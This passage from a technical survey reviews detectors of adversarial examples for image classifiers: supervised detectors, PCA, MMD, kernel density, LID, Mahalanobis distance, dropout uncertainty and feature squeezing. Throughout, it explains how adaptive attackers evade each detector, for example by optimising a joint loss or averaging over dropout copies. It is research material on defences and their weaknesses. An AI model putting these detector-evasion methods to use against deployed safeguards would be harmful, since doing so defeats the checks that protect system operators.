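The last column shows the results when the attacker tried to evade the detector. For the extra-class design, Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on the retrained classifier. For the other two, they attacked the classifier and detector merged into one function, as described earlier. The attacks on the first two designs succeeded every time, with 10% and 13% more distortion than an undefended network requires. On CIFAR-10, the increase for these designs was below 5%.

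The third design raised the distortion by 34%, to 0.227, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals. If the attacker spreads a distortion of 0.227 evenly over the image, each value changes by about one brightness step.

Hiding the detector's weights made little difference. In the transfer test described earlier, 98% of attacks succeeded against the extra-class design, and Carlini and Wagner report identical results for the separate network. To test the third design, they trained two detectors on separate halves of the MNIST training data and let the attacker see the classifier and one detector. Of the examples that evaded the visible detector, 84% also evaded the hidden one. With high-confidence examples, the rate rose to 98%, but these examples required 28% more distortion.

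### What the detector learns

The training set typically contains one altered version of each clean image, made by one attack algorithm. The detector can learn any property that separates these images from the clean ones, whether or not an attack needs that property to succeed.

MNIST shows how easy this can be. Most of a digit's background is black, and the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.275 turns many of those pixels the same dark grey. A detector could catch nearly all of these images by counting pixels of that shade, and it would almost never flag a clean digit. But it would miss JSMA, which altered only about 20 pixels per image in Grosse and colleagues' measurements.

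Nobody has shown that the trained detectors use this particular rule, but their failures resemble those such a rule would produce. When Grosse and colleagues trained their classifier only on fast gradient sign images, it flagged 9.6% of JSMA images. A version trained on JSMA images did much better on fast gradient sign images, flagging 77% of those with ε = 0.1 and 97% of those with ε = 0.275.

Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on either attack performed poorly on the other. They compared this gap to the one between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where a model trained on one dataset does badly on the other. Their detector's accuracy on a set of adversarial images was always close to either 100% or 0, as one would expect if it responded to a trace that some attacks leave and others don't. A detector trained on both attacks recognised more than 99% of the adversarial images from each. This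 makes it useful against those two attacks but gives little reason to expect it to work against a third.

Metzen and colleagues reported more encouraging results, though these were also lopsided. Their detectors usually worked against attacks that were weaker than the training attack or used a larger budget, but often failed against attacks that were stronger or used a smaller budget. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method was only 61% accurate against DeepFool, a stronger attack that moves an image towards the nearest boundary between classes. A detector trained on DeepFool was at least 81% accurate against all five attacks they tried.

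One of their failures came from poor training. A detector trained on an iterative attack with a small L2 budget did no better than chance against that attack, but a detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget recognised the small-budget images with 78% accuracy. The small-budget images therefore contained detectable traces that the first detector had not learned to find. A poorly trained detector can make an attack look harder to detect than it is, just as a weak attack can make a detector look robust.

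Metzen and colleagues suggest that many different perturbations could fool the classifier on a given image, and that a detector generalises only if different attacks select among them in a consistent way. This seems roughly right, and it explains why it is much harder to defend against an adaptive attacker, who will choose whichever perturbation the detector fails to recognise.

### Training on attacks against the detector

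The natural reply is to include those perturbations in the training data. Metzen and colleagues proposed this in their original paper. They first built an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in a direction that suits both of the attacker's aims:

x ← clip( x + α · [ (1 − w) · sign(∇ₓ J_cls) + w · sign(∇ₓ J_det) ] )

J_cls is the classifier's error, and J_det is the detector's error when the right answer is "adversarial". The number w, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the detector. The step size is α, and "clip" keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. When each pixel could change by at most one brightness step and w was 0.3 or 0.4, this attack reduced the detector to roughly chance level and cut the classifier's accuracy to less than 30%.

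They then trained a new detector on adversarial images from this attack, recalculating the images throughout training to target the detector's current weights and choosing w at random each time. The new detector was more than 70% accurate for every w they tried. That is clearly better than chance, but up to about three in ten decisions were still wrong at a very small budget, and the test used the same attack as training. Carlini and Wagner's re-test covered only the ordinary version of the detector.

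The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows why this kind of training can help. The adaptive attacker moved the clean point (1, 0) to (0.4, −0.1), a distance of 0.608. This lowered the score x₁ + 4·x₂ to zero while keeping |x₂| within the detector's limit of 0.1. Suppose the detector also flags every input with |x₁| below 0.5 after training on such points. An accepted input with x₁ at or above 0.5 now has a score of at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the classifier still outputs "A". To get "B", the attacker has to move the point across the flagged strip to (−0.5, 0), a distance of 1.5.

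The extra protection causes no false alarms if no clean inputs lie in the strip. If many do, the detector has to either reject them or leave gaps that an attacker can use. With real images, nobody can draw the strip, so the defender has to rely on an attack algorithm to find points in it.

*GAT* (2019) writes this search into the training objective. The system has one detector per class, and detector k has to give a high score to clean images of class k. For an image x of any other class, training minimises

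max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of hₖ(x + δ)

where hₖ is the detector's score and δ is the perturbation. This is the highest score that any permitted alteration of x can reach. If it stayed below the threshold for every image and every wrong class, no adversarial example could get through, and the strong form of the intrinsic-difference assumption would hold as far as altered images are concerned. In practice, training can only approximate the maximum with an attack, and success on the training images does not guarantee success on new ones.

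Tramèr and colleagues cut this per-class detector's robust accuracy to 11%, from the 30% its designers had measured with their own attack. An ordinary undefended network would probably keep less than 11%, so the training helped, but only about a third as much as the designers' result had suggested.

Later papers report much larger gains. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023), the detector caught only 50.67% of adversarial examples that the attacker had refined against it for 20 iterations, but 95.74% after five passes of training on such examples. Testing again used the same type of attack as training (projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard iterative attack), so it is hard to say how much of the gain would hold against an attack designed by someone else. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) also proposes adversarial training for detectors.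 One reason it gives is that most detectors have faced only attackers who do not know about them.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

That complaint still applies to some new work. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers and trains models on them. Thirty-nine of the numbers describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and nine describe how much fine and coarse detail the image contains. The other three measure edges, texture, and distance from a reference set of normal images. The models have between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters, very few for this field, and do not need access to the classifier.

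Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.75% when the training and test attacks were the same, and between 86.17% and 99.6% when they differed. The tests covered the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images. These cross-attack results are far better than those from 2017. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a detector trained only on PGD kept a high area under the ROC curve on four unseen attacks. That paper also separately tests attacks aimed at the detector.

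Better features may therefore largely solve the problem of poor generalisation across published attacks. But Yang and colleagues report no attack on their own detector, and it seems an attacker could control the features it uses. They say their method reveals "the intrinsic differences between clean and adversarial samples", and offer two theorems in support.

The first theorem is that an adversarial example's 51 numbers differ from the clean image's by at least as much as two of those numbers do. This is true of any list of numbers, and the guaranteed difference is zero if the attacker leaves those two unchanged. The second is that a straight boundary separates the altered image from the original if the shift is large enough. The proof uses a new boundary for each pair of images, which is possible for any two distinct points. But a detector needs one boundary that works for all images, including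 those made to cross it, and the theorems do not show that one exists.

Detectors that use a classifier's inner activations stop working when the defender replaces the classifier, because the activations change. *GraphRectify*, from October 2026, addresses this problem. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take activations from four depths of the classifier, compress each into a list of 128 numbers, and feed the lists to a network that models how they relate. For a new classifier, they keep this network fixed and train only the parts that convert the new activations into the kind of input it was trained on, using the old classifier's activations on the same image as a guide.

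Reusing the old detector without this step gave an area under the ROC curve of 29.9%, well below the 50% of random guessing. The translation raised it to 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. With only 1% of the training data, however, training from scratch worked better. At a fixed threshold, the translated detector was 70.8% accurate. These figures are averages over three datasets, three pairs of classifiers and four attacks, all designed to fool the classifier and the detector together within an L∞ budget of 8/255.

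The attacks may have been too weak. The single-step attack lowered the area to 83.6%, while the 100-step attack lowered it only to 91.2%. Athalye and colleagues list a single-step attack doing better than an iterative one as a warning sign of a poor search. The comparison is imperfect, because the area measures only how well the images evade the detector, and the single-step attack may have fooled the classifier less often. All four attacks also gave the two aims equal weight throughout, and Bryniarski and colleagues had shown how a fixed weighting can make a search fail. Vashagh and Razavi-Far themselves call for stronger adaptive attacks in future work.

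Their next paper, *Learning to Verify*, from November 2026, trains the detector on attacks against it. The system keeps the original classifier and adds a second one, the verifier, which starts as a copy. During training, an attack searches for images that make the classifier give a chosen wrong label and make the verifier fail to give the right one. The attack also tries to make the classifier's activations resemble those of clean images from the wrong class, using a stored "signature" of typical activations for each class. The verifier then learns to give these images their original labels.

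In use, the score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1, and the system would probably accept the image. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier, and the system rejects images on which the two models disagree strongly enough. As is usual with such training, the verifier is less accurate on clean images, at 85.7% on CIFAR-10 against 93.4% for the original classifier.

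Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the system with attacks that targeted both models. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of adversarial examples got past it, and this share hardly changed with two attack procedures not used in training. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught only 21.5% of the examples. Four simpler detectors, each facing an attack on its own score, let through at least 98%.

They also tested the system with parts removed. When it was not trained on attacks against the verifier, 99.8% of adversarial examples got through, compared with 53.8% for the full system in the same experiment. The detector in *GraphRectify* had no such training either, which is another reason to suspect that its score would fall under a better attack. The signatures improved accuracy on clean images but did not help detection. Without them, only 51% of adversarial examples got through in the main CIFAR-10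 test.

The benefit of this training depends a lot on the type of perturbation. The verifier was trained only on L∞ attacks, and the L2 attack mentioned earlier got past it about 96% of the time on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, a dataset with fewer labelled images, the figure was 38%, and the paper does not establish why. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest training on several kinds of perturbation at once, much as Gong and colleagues did when they mixed two attacks in 2017.

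## Detectors that measure distance from clean data

A detector trained on examples of attacks learns the traces of those attacks and may miss others. One way to avoid this is to model only clean data and reject any input that doesn't fit, much as a bank flags a payment unlike a customer's usual ones. In principle, such a detector could catch attacks that nobody has invented yet.

These detectors work only if adversarial examples lie away from clean data, off the manifold of natural images. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, call this the main assumption behind detectors. Nobody can describe that manifold explicitly, so the defender also needs a measurable proxy for distance from it, and researchers have tried several.

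### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. The defender subtracts the average image from every training image, computes the covariance matrix C of the pixels, and factors it as C = UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are the directions, called principal components, and the diagonal of Σ holds the variance along each, from largest to smallest. For a new image x, also with the average subtracted, the defender computes

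z = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

Each entry of z is the image's position along one component, measured in that component's standard deviations. This step is called whitening.

Suppose an image has just two neighbouring pixels, each with a variance of 0.05, and their covariance is 0.04 because neighbours tend to be bright or dark together. The first component is "both brighter", with a variance of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The second is "one brighter, the other darker", with a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 is as large a change in L2 distance as brightening one by 0.1 and darkening the other by 0.1, but the first change moves the image 0.47 standard deviations along its component and the second moves it 1.41. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, so it magnifies changes that are rare in clean data relative to common ones.

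Hendrycks and Gimpel scored each image by the variance of the last entries of z, starting from the 700th of 784 on MNIST and the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10. Against the fast gradient sign method, the area under the ROC curve was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Against an iterative attack, it was 100% on MNIST and between 92% and 93% on the other two.

On MNIST, the separation was almost implausibly large, with every fast gradient sign image scoring more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average for clean images.

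### The border of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner repeated the MNIST experiment with their own attack and traced the difference between clean and adversarial images to the black border around the digits. When they averaged the absolute value of each coefficient over many images, the two sets differed greatly on the late components but not on the early ones.

Components along which clean images hardly vary come last, so the last components of MNIST consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always zero in clean digits. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. The score that Hendrycks and Gimpel used on MNIST covers about 85 components, including these 74.

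A share of 10⁻³⁰ of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 10⁻¹⁵ of the images' overall spread, which is about the size of a computer's rounding errors. Whitening divides by this number, so if an attack makes a border pixel even slightly grey, the whitened coefficient becomes enormous. The detector worked so well on MNIST because of this property of the dataset, which has little to do with what makes the classifier give a wrong answer.

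On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference disappeared under Carlini and Wagner's attack. The detector had probably succeeded there earlier in large part because the perturbations were large. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a fast gradient sign step of 10/255, which gives an L2 distortion of up to 2.17. That maximum is about 13 times the mean distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack on their undefended network.

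Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty to the iterative attack to keep the detector's score within one standard deviation of the clean average. Under this constraint, the attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that evasion appeared difficult.

The search was probably at fault, at least on MNIST. The attack moved in steps of 1/255, and the permitted band was so narrow that almost any step touching the border would overshoot it. Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by letting the attack change only the first *k* components, which leaves the late coefficients, and therefore the score, exactly as they were in the clean image. The detector did not flag the resulting adversarial examples.

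### Whether attacks need the late components

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proposed a defence that reduces each image to its first K principal components and trains the classifier on those alone, so changes to the rest have no effect. The defence assumes that adversarial examples depend on the late components, in which case an attack restricted to the early ones would need much more distortion. It is not strictly a detector, though Carlini and Wagner counted it among the ten detection methods they tested.

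They trained 26 such classifiers on MNIST, with K between 9 and 784. The hardest to attack kept 25 components and needed nearly three times as much distortion as the one that kept all 784. This is weak evidence for the idea because the baseline is weak. All 26 were simple networks that ignore which pixels are neighbours, and such networks are easy to attack. Almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard type for images, was harder to fool than the best of the 26, even with no defence. The convolutional network was also more accurate, at 99.5% against about 97%.

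Carlini and Wagner then separated the two effects. They reduced each image to its first K components, converted the result back into an image, and trained a convolutional network on these images. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original images, which suggests that attackers on MNIST lose little or nothing by doing without the late components.

### Principal components of hidden layers

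Li and Li (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied PCA to a network's inner activations instead of image pixels. They compared 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs with 4,000 adversarial ones at the fourteenth layer of a standard network. Along the first two components, the adversarial examples lay in the middle of the clean ones and could not be separated from them. But some lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average along components ranked in the thousands.

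A detector built on these late components easily reached 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it because the late components contribute almost nothing to the classification. An attacker who knew of the detector could therefore remove the traces from them and still fool the network. The same argument applies to any feature that the classifier barely uses.

Li and Li's final design treats the output of each convolutional layer as a collection of many small samples from one image. It summarises them by their average PCA coefficients, extreme values and quartiles, and passes the summaries to a chain of simple classifiers, one per layer. The detector accepts an image as soon as one classifier labels it normal, and flags it only if every classifier labels it suspicious. Its accuracy was 83% and 91% on the two networks they tested. They also argued that attackers could not follow gradients through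 such summaries, but this is a form of gradient masking, which attackers can often get around with an approximation.

Carlini and Wagner did not need to design an attack to evade the detector when they re-tested it. The first stage caught 62% of their adversarial examples on MNIST while flagging 37% of clean images, and 56% on CIFAR-10 while flagging 40%. They report that the full chain had false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. However, they describe the chain as rejecting an image if any stage does, which is the reverse of the original rule, so these rates may not apply to Li and Li's detector. The first-stage results don't depend on the rule and are still poor, though Li and Li had also found early layers to be weak on one of their networks.

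### Comparing whole sets of images

Grosse and colleagues asked an easier question. Given one set of images known to be clean and another that is either all clean or all adversarial, can a statistical test tell which? They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(X, Y) = max over f in F of [ average of f over X − average of f over Y ]

Here f is any function that turns an image into a number, and F is a large family of smooth functions. The test searches F for the function whose average differs most between the two sets. If the sets differed only in brightness, a function that measures brightness would reveal the difference.

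Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. For the usual choice of F, the squared MMD depends only on a similarity k between pairs of images, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows:

MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 · average k between X and Y

If images within each set have an average similarity of 0.8, and images from different sets have an average similarity of 0.6, the squared MMD is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. To judge whether a value is large, the tester pools the images, splits them at random many times, and counts how many splits give a value at least as large. If fewer than 5% do, the tester concludes that the sets come from different distributions.

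Grosse and colleagues called a detection confident if all 200 repetitions of the test found a difference. On MNIST, confident detection took 50 fast gradient sign images or 100 JSMA images. An attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image escaped detection even with 500 images. The test cannot identify which images in a set are adversarial, so it could at best warn an operator that an attack is under way.

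The MMD also responds to changes unrelated to attacks. In Grosse and colleagues' measurements, the MMD between the training images and ordinary test images was 0.105. It rose to 0.14 for JSMA images and 0.281 for fast gradient sign images with ε = 0.07, but flipping the images gave 0.306.

With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the MMD test found no significant difference between clean and adversarial images, whether it used 100 MNIST images or all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The attacker had not tried to evade the test. Since MMD is among the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data, Carlini and Wagner argue that statistical tests will not detect adversarial examples unless the tests are changed significantly.

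For MNIST this argument is too strong, because their own border-pixel finding contradicts it. With the same attack on the same dataset, the principal-component score could pick out individual adversarial images, while MMD failed to detect a set of 100. The difference was real, but MMD was not sensitive to it because the similarity k depends on the ordinary distance between two images, and slightly greying the border hardly changes the distance between a 3 and a 7. The argument is stronger for CIFAR-10, where the principal-component score found nothing either.

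### Density in the last hidden layer

Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows. Feinman and colleagues therefore measured distance in the classifier's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. Let φ(x) be the list of activations there, and let X_t be the training images of class t, the class that the classifier predicts for x. The kernel density is

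K(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ over s in X_t of exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

Each training image of the predicted class gets a score between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if its activations are near those of x. The density is the average of these scores, and the detector treats a low density as suspicious. With a bandwidth of σ = 1 and three training images at distances of 1, 1 and 2, the density is (0.368 + 0.368 + 0.018)/3 ≈ 0.25. If the distances are 2, 2 and 3, it drops to about 0.012. The bandwidth sets how quickly the scores fall with distance. If it is too small, the density has gaps between training images, and if it is too large, the density hardly varies.

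An adversarial example that the classifier calls "cat" has low density if it lies far from the real cats, but density is little help if the example lies very near them without being one of them. To catch such cases, Feinman and colleagues added a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. They fitted a rule combining the two measures on examples of attacks, and it had an area under the ROC curve of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

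They also found that a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack produced an adversarial example with a lower density than its original for 98.4% of MNIST images and 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images. In Carlini and Wagner's own test on CIFAR-10, however, the adversarial example had a higher density than its original in 80% of cases, so by this measure it looked more like clean data than the original did.

The two experiments used different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues used the one that limits the number of changed pixels, and its mean L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 was 2.70, about 16 times the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner needed with the L2 version. The classifiers also differed, with accuracies of 82.6% and 91.5%. Nobody seems to have established which difference matters most, but a detector that works only against the attack with larger distortion isn't much use.

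An altered picture of a dog can look like a more typical cat than the original looked like a dog. The classifier chooses its answer from the activations in its last hidden layer, so to get the answer "cat", the attacker has to move these activations towards those that cats usually produce. This tends to raise the density for "cat". Feinman and colleagues had seen this on MNIST, where the density for the wrong class rose step by step during an iterative attack. If the original dog was unusual, its density for "dog" was already low.

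On MNIST, the detector caught Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack. Their two-stage attack evaded it but raised the mean distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point a person may start to notice the changes. They suggest that the detector amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by the training examples closest to it, and that such classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

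Keeping the defender's density estimate secret gave no extra protection. In one test, the defender used 95% of the training images, and the attacker built a separate density estimate from the remaining 5%. The attack succeeded with the same distortion as before.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance, whereas density depends on how near the neighbours are. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³. The exponent is the dimension. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the search radius around one of them should find about four times as many neighbours, even if the sheet sits in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

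Let F(r) be the share of data points within distance r of x. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the limit of r · F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) ≈ −[ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

The estimate is about 1.7 for neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and about 5.8 for neighbours at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. A high value means that few neighbours are very close and many are at nearly the same distance.

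Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Because an attack can change every pixel, it can push an image off the low-dimensional surface on which its class lies, to a place where its neighbours come from several such surfaces. To illustrate LID's advantage over density, they compare a clean point with an adversarial one. Both have 50 nearby neighbours at the same mean distance and the same kernel density of 0.92, but the LID is 1.53 for the clean point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

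The detector by Ma and colleagues estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer of the network, using as few as 20 neighbours from a random batch of 100 training images. A classifier trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images then uses these estimates to decide whether an input is adversarial, so this detector also relies on examples of attacks. It generally outperformed earlier measures, including kernel density, against five attacks on three datasets. Ma and colleagues presented it as a proof of concept, ran the attacks with default settings, and left high-confidence attacks to future work.

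In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector on adversarial examples of varying confidence and on examples transferred from a different network. They found limitations in both experiments, and LID was ineffective against the transferred examples. Athalye and colleagues defeated the same detector with high-confidence examples.

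### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density and LID, as used above, treat all directions in the space of activations alike. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, corrected for the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others. They compute the mean activations μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is

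M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the list of activations. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and M(x) is high when x is close to the nearest class mean. Suppose activations vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A point 2 units from the mean in the first direction has a squared distance of 1, and a point 2 units away in the second has a squared distance of 16. This is the same whitening as in PCA, applied to activations and measured from the nearest class mean.

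The formula assumes that the activations of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues point out that such data would lead to exactly the type of formula that a softmax classifier uses. This doesn't prove that real activations fit the assumption, but choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the original classifier, which is some evidence that they do.

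The full detector computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with weights fitted on validation examples. Before scoring, it also shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises the score, which helped separate normal from abnormal inputs in Lee and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, with 5% false positives, the detector caught 95.8% of examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 82.9% for LID. Lee and colleagues also report that a version tuned only on the fast gradient sign method could detect three stronger attacks. All these attacks target only the classifier, so the results support only the weak form of the intrinsic-difference assumption.

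### Attacking the distance itself

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested an attack whose objective includes the Mahalanobis distance. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, the resulting images differ greatly from the clean originals but are still classified correctly by the originals' labels. At an L2 distance of 12, about 70 times what Carlini and Wagner needed to fool their CIFAR-10 network, the images look like coloured noise. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the clean images but only 9% of the altered ones, while the classifier gave every altered image the same label as before with almost complete confidence.

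The attacker minimises

J(x′, y) + λ · d(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε

where J is the classifier's error on the original label y, d is the Mahalanobis distance of the activations and λ sets its weight. Here ε is a minimum distance, whereas a perturbation budget is a maximum. With λ = 0, the attacker ignores the detector.

The table shows the share of inputs that two detectors flagged on CIFAR-10, each with a threshold set for 5% false positives. The softmax detector flags an input if the classifier's largest probability is low.

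| Input | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial examples (PGD) | 98% | 0% |
| Photographs of house numbers (SVHN) | 70% | 53% |
| Large alterations that keep the label, λ = 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Large alterations that keep the label, λ = 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

When the attacker gave the distance a tiny weight, detection fell from 100% to 0%, while the attack succeeded just as often and the alteration stayed almost the same size. The attacker did not need the defender's exact detector, since a second one that Borji fitted on separate data also flagged none of the images. The same happened with an adversarially trained classifier.

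Borji's experiment shows that a short distance in activation space does not mean that an image resembles clean data, since the detector accepted images that hardly anyone could recognise. The network maps a vast number of different images to similar activations, and an attacker can search among them. The experiment does not test ordinary attacks, in which the attacker must change the label and can change the image only slightly. Evasion may be much easier for Borji's attacker, who has neither restriction.

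The 98% for ordinary adversarial examples was measured against an attacker who ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker could try to match the activations of a clean image from the wrong class, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend, but Borji's experiment doesn't measure how much distortion that would take. The 0% for softmax confidence is less surprising, because PGD pushes the classifier towards high confidence in the wrong answer. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that checks on the softmax output work against attacks that stop at about 50% confidence, but that an attacker can evade them by accepting more distortion.

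Other distances did no better in Borji's tests. A detector that compared only the direction of the activations with those of nearby training images never flagged the large alterations, even at λ = 0. A Mahalanobis detector on an earlier layer caught 22% when the attacker targeted only the last hidden layer, but none when the attacker targeted both layers. A variant with a separate covariance matrix for each class caught nothing once its threshold was set properly. Borji had first set the threshold on the same images used to fit the detector. With that threshold, it flagged 100% of the adversarial images at every λ, but also 77% of new clean images.

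The type of network also mattered. On a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the Mahalanobis detector caught at most half of the large alterations, even when the attacker did not try to evade it.

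## Detectors that test how stable a prediction is

A third family of detectors slightly changes the input or the network and checks whether the classifier still gives the same answer. Adversarial examples might fail this test because many attacks stop right beside the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, and because the perturbation is usually a fine pattern that blurring or rounding might destroy.

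These detectors all follow much the same procedure. The defender classifies the input, perturbs it (or the network), classifies again, and measures how much the predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the input. The defender can set the threshold using only clean images, so most of these detectors don't need examples of attacks.

### Where the attacker stops

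The earlier two-dimensional example shows why this can work against an oblivious attacker. The classifier outputs "A" if x₁ + 4·x₂ is positive and "B" if negative, and the clean point (1, 0) lies 0.243 from the line where the output changes. Suppose a detector adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction and counts how often the output changes. At the clean point, the noise changes the output less than 1% of the time. An oblivious attacker stops just past the line, where noise changes the output about half the time, so the detector easily flags the result.

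But the attacker can move the point further, to (0.882, −0.471), the mirror image of the clean point across the line. The classifier labels this point "B", and noise changes the label exactly as rarely as it did at the clean point, so this test can no longer distinguish the two. The perturbation is now 0.485 long instead of 0.243.

If the boundary is straight, an attacker can match the stability of a clean input by doubling the distortion. Real boundaries are curved, and the distortion needed varies between detectors. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it ranged from no increase to about five times as much.

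### Dropout uncertainty

The second detector of Feinman and colleagues uses dropout to disturb the network and leaves the image alone. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one neuron. This detector keeps it on and classifies the same image L times, each time with different neurons switched off. If Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r, the uncertainty is

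U(x) = (1/L) · Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) · Σᵣ Fᵣ(x) ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This equals the variance of each class's probability across the runs, added up over the classes. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. Suppose there are two classes and two runs, which give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3). The sums of squares are 0.82 and 0.58, with an average of 0.70. The average prediction is (0.8, 0.2), whose sum of squares is 0.68, so U = 0.02.

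Carlini and Wagner used the same threshold on MNIST, with 30 runs per image. At this setting, the detector caught 96% of fast gradient sign and JSMA images and flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones. When they used their own attack, still without trying to evade detection, the detector caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result surprised them because the density detector from the same designers had failed completely on that dataset.

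As described earlier, the detector still caught 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack, but their second succeeded 98% of the time. The second attack minimises the average of the usual logit loss over K fixed copies of the network, Z₁ to Z_K, each with different neurons switched off:

ℓ′(x′) = (1/K) · Σⱼ max( max{Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zⱼ(x′)ₜ , −κ )

This attack needed more distortion than one on an undefended network. On MNIST, the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, a level at which people may begin to notice the changes. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest distortion any of the ten detectors required, although their figure for the density detector is slightly higher, at 3.81. On CIFAR-10, distortion rose fivefold to 1.1, or about five brightness steps per value if spread evenly over the image.

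Dropout did better than the other nine detectors because of its randomness. The attacker has to fool almost every network that dropout might produce, instead of a single network they can inspect. This is much like making an example that transfers to an unknown model. On CIFAR-10, transferable examples need about four times as much distortion as ordinary ones, which would explain most of the increase in distortion.

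The detector therefore removes much of the advantage of knowing the weights. An attacker who doesn't know them can do almost as well. MNIST examples made for one network evaded a second network, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with 15% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner count this reduced advantage in the detector's favour, and in 2017 they considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. They suggest that randomisation might detect adversarial examples if someone found a way to stop the examples from transferring between networks.

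### Blurring and feature squeezing

Li and Li, who proposed the chain of simple classifiers on hidden layers, also tried replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it before classifying the image. They called this "overly simplistic" but found that it undid many fast gradient sign attacks. A defender can turn it into a detector by checking whether the averaging changes the predicted label.

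Carlini and Wagner found that blurring also worked well against their own attack when the attacker did not know about the defence. At κ = 0, where the attack stops at the decision boundary, 80% of the adversarial examples no longer fooled the classifier once blurred. To still fool it after blurring, an example needed higher confidence and about three times the distortion.

Blurring added no protection against an adaptive attacker, who needed no more distortion on average than without it. Averaging a block of pixels is equivalent to applying a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so the attacker can treat the blur as the network's first layer and run the usual attack on the combined network. Because the blur is the same on every run, the attacker has to fool only one slightly different network.

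This attack had to fool the classifier only on the blurred image. Xu and colleagues' detector, feature squeezing, compares the predictions for the original and several simplified copies, so an attacker has to get the same wrong answer on all of them with similar probabilities. This is harder, but the simplifications are few and fixed, so the attacker can average the loss over the copies, as in the dropout attack, and treat rounding as if it did nothing when calculating gradients. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists feature squeezing among defences that later work has shown to be insufficient.

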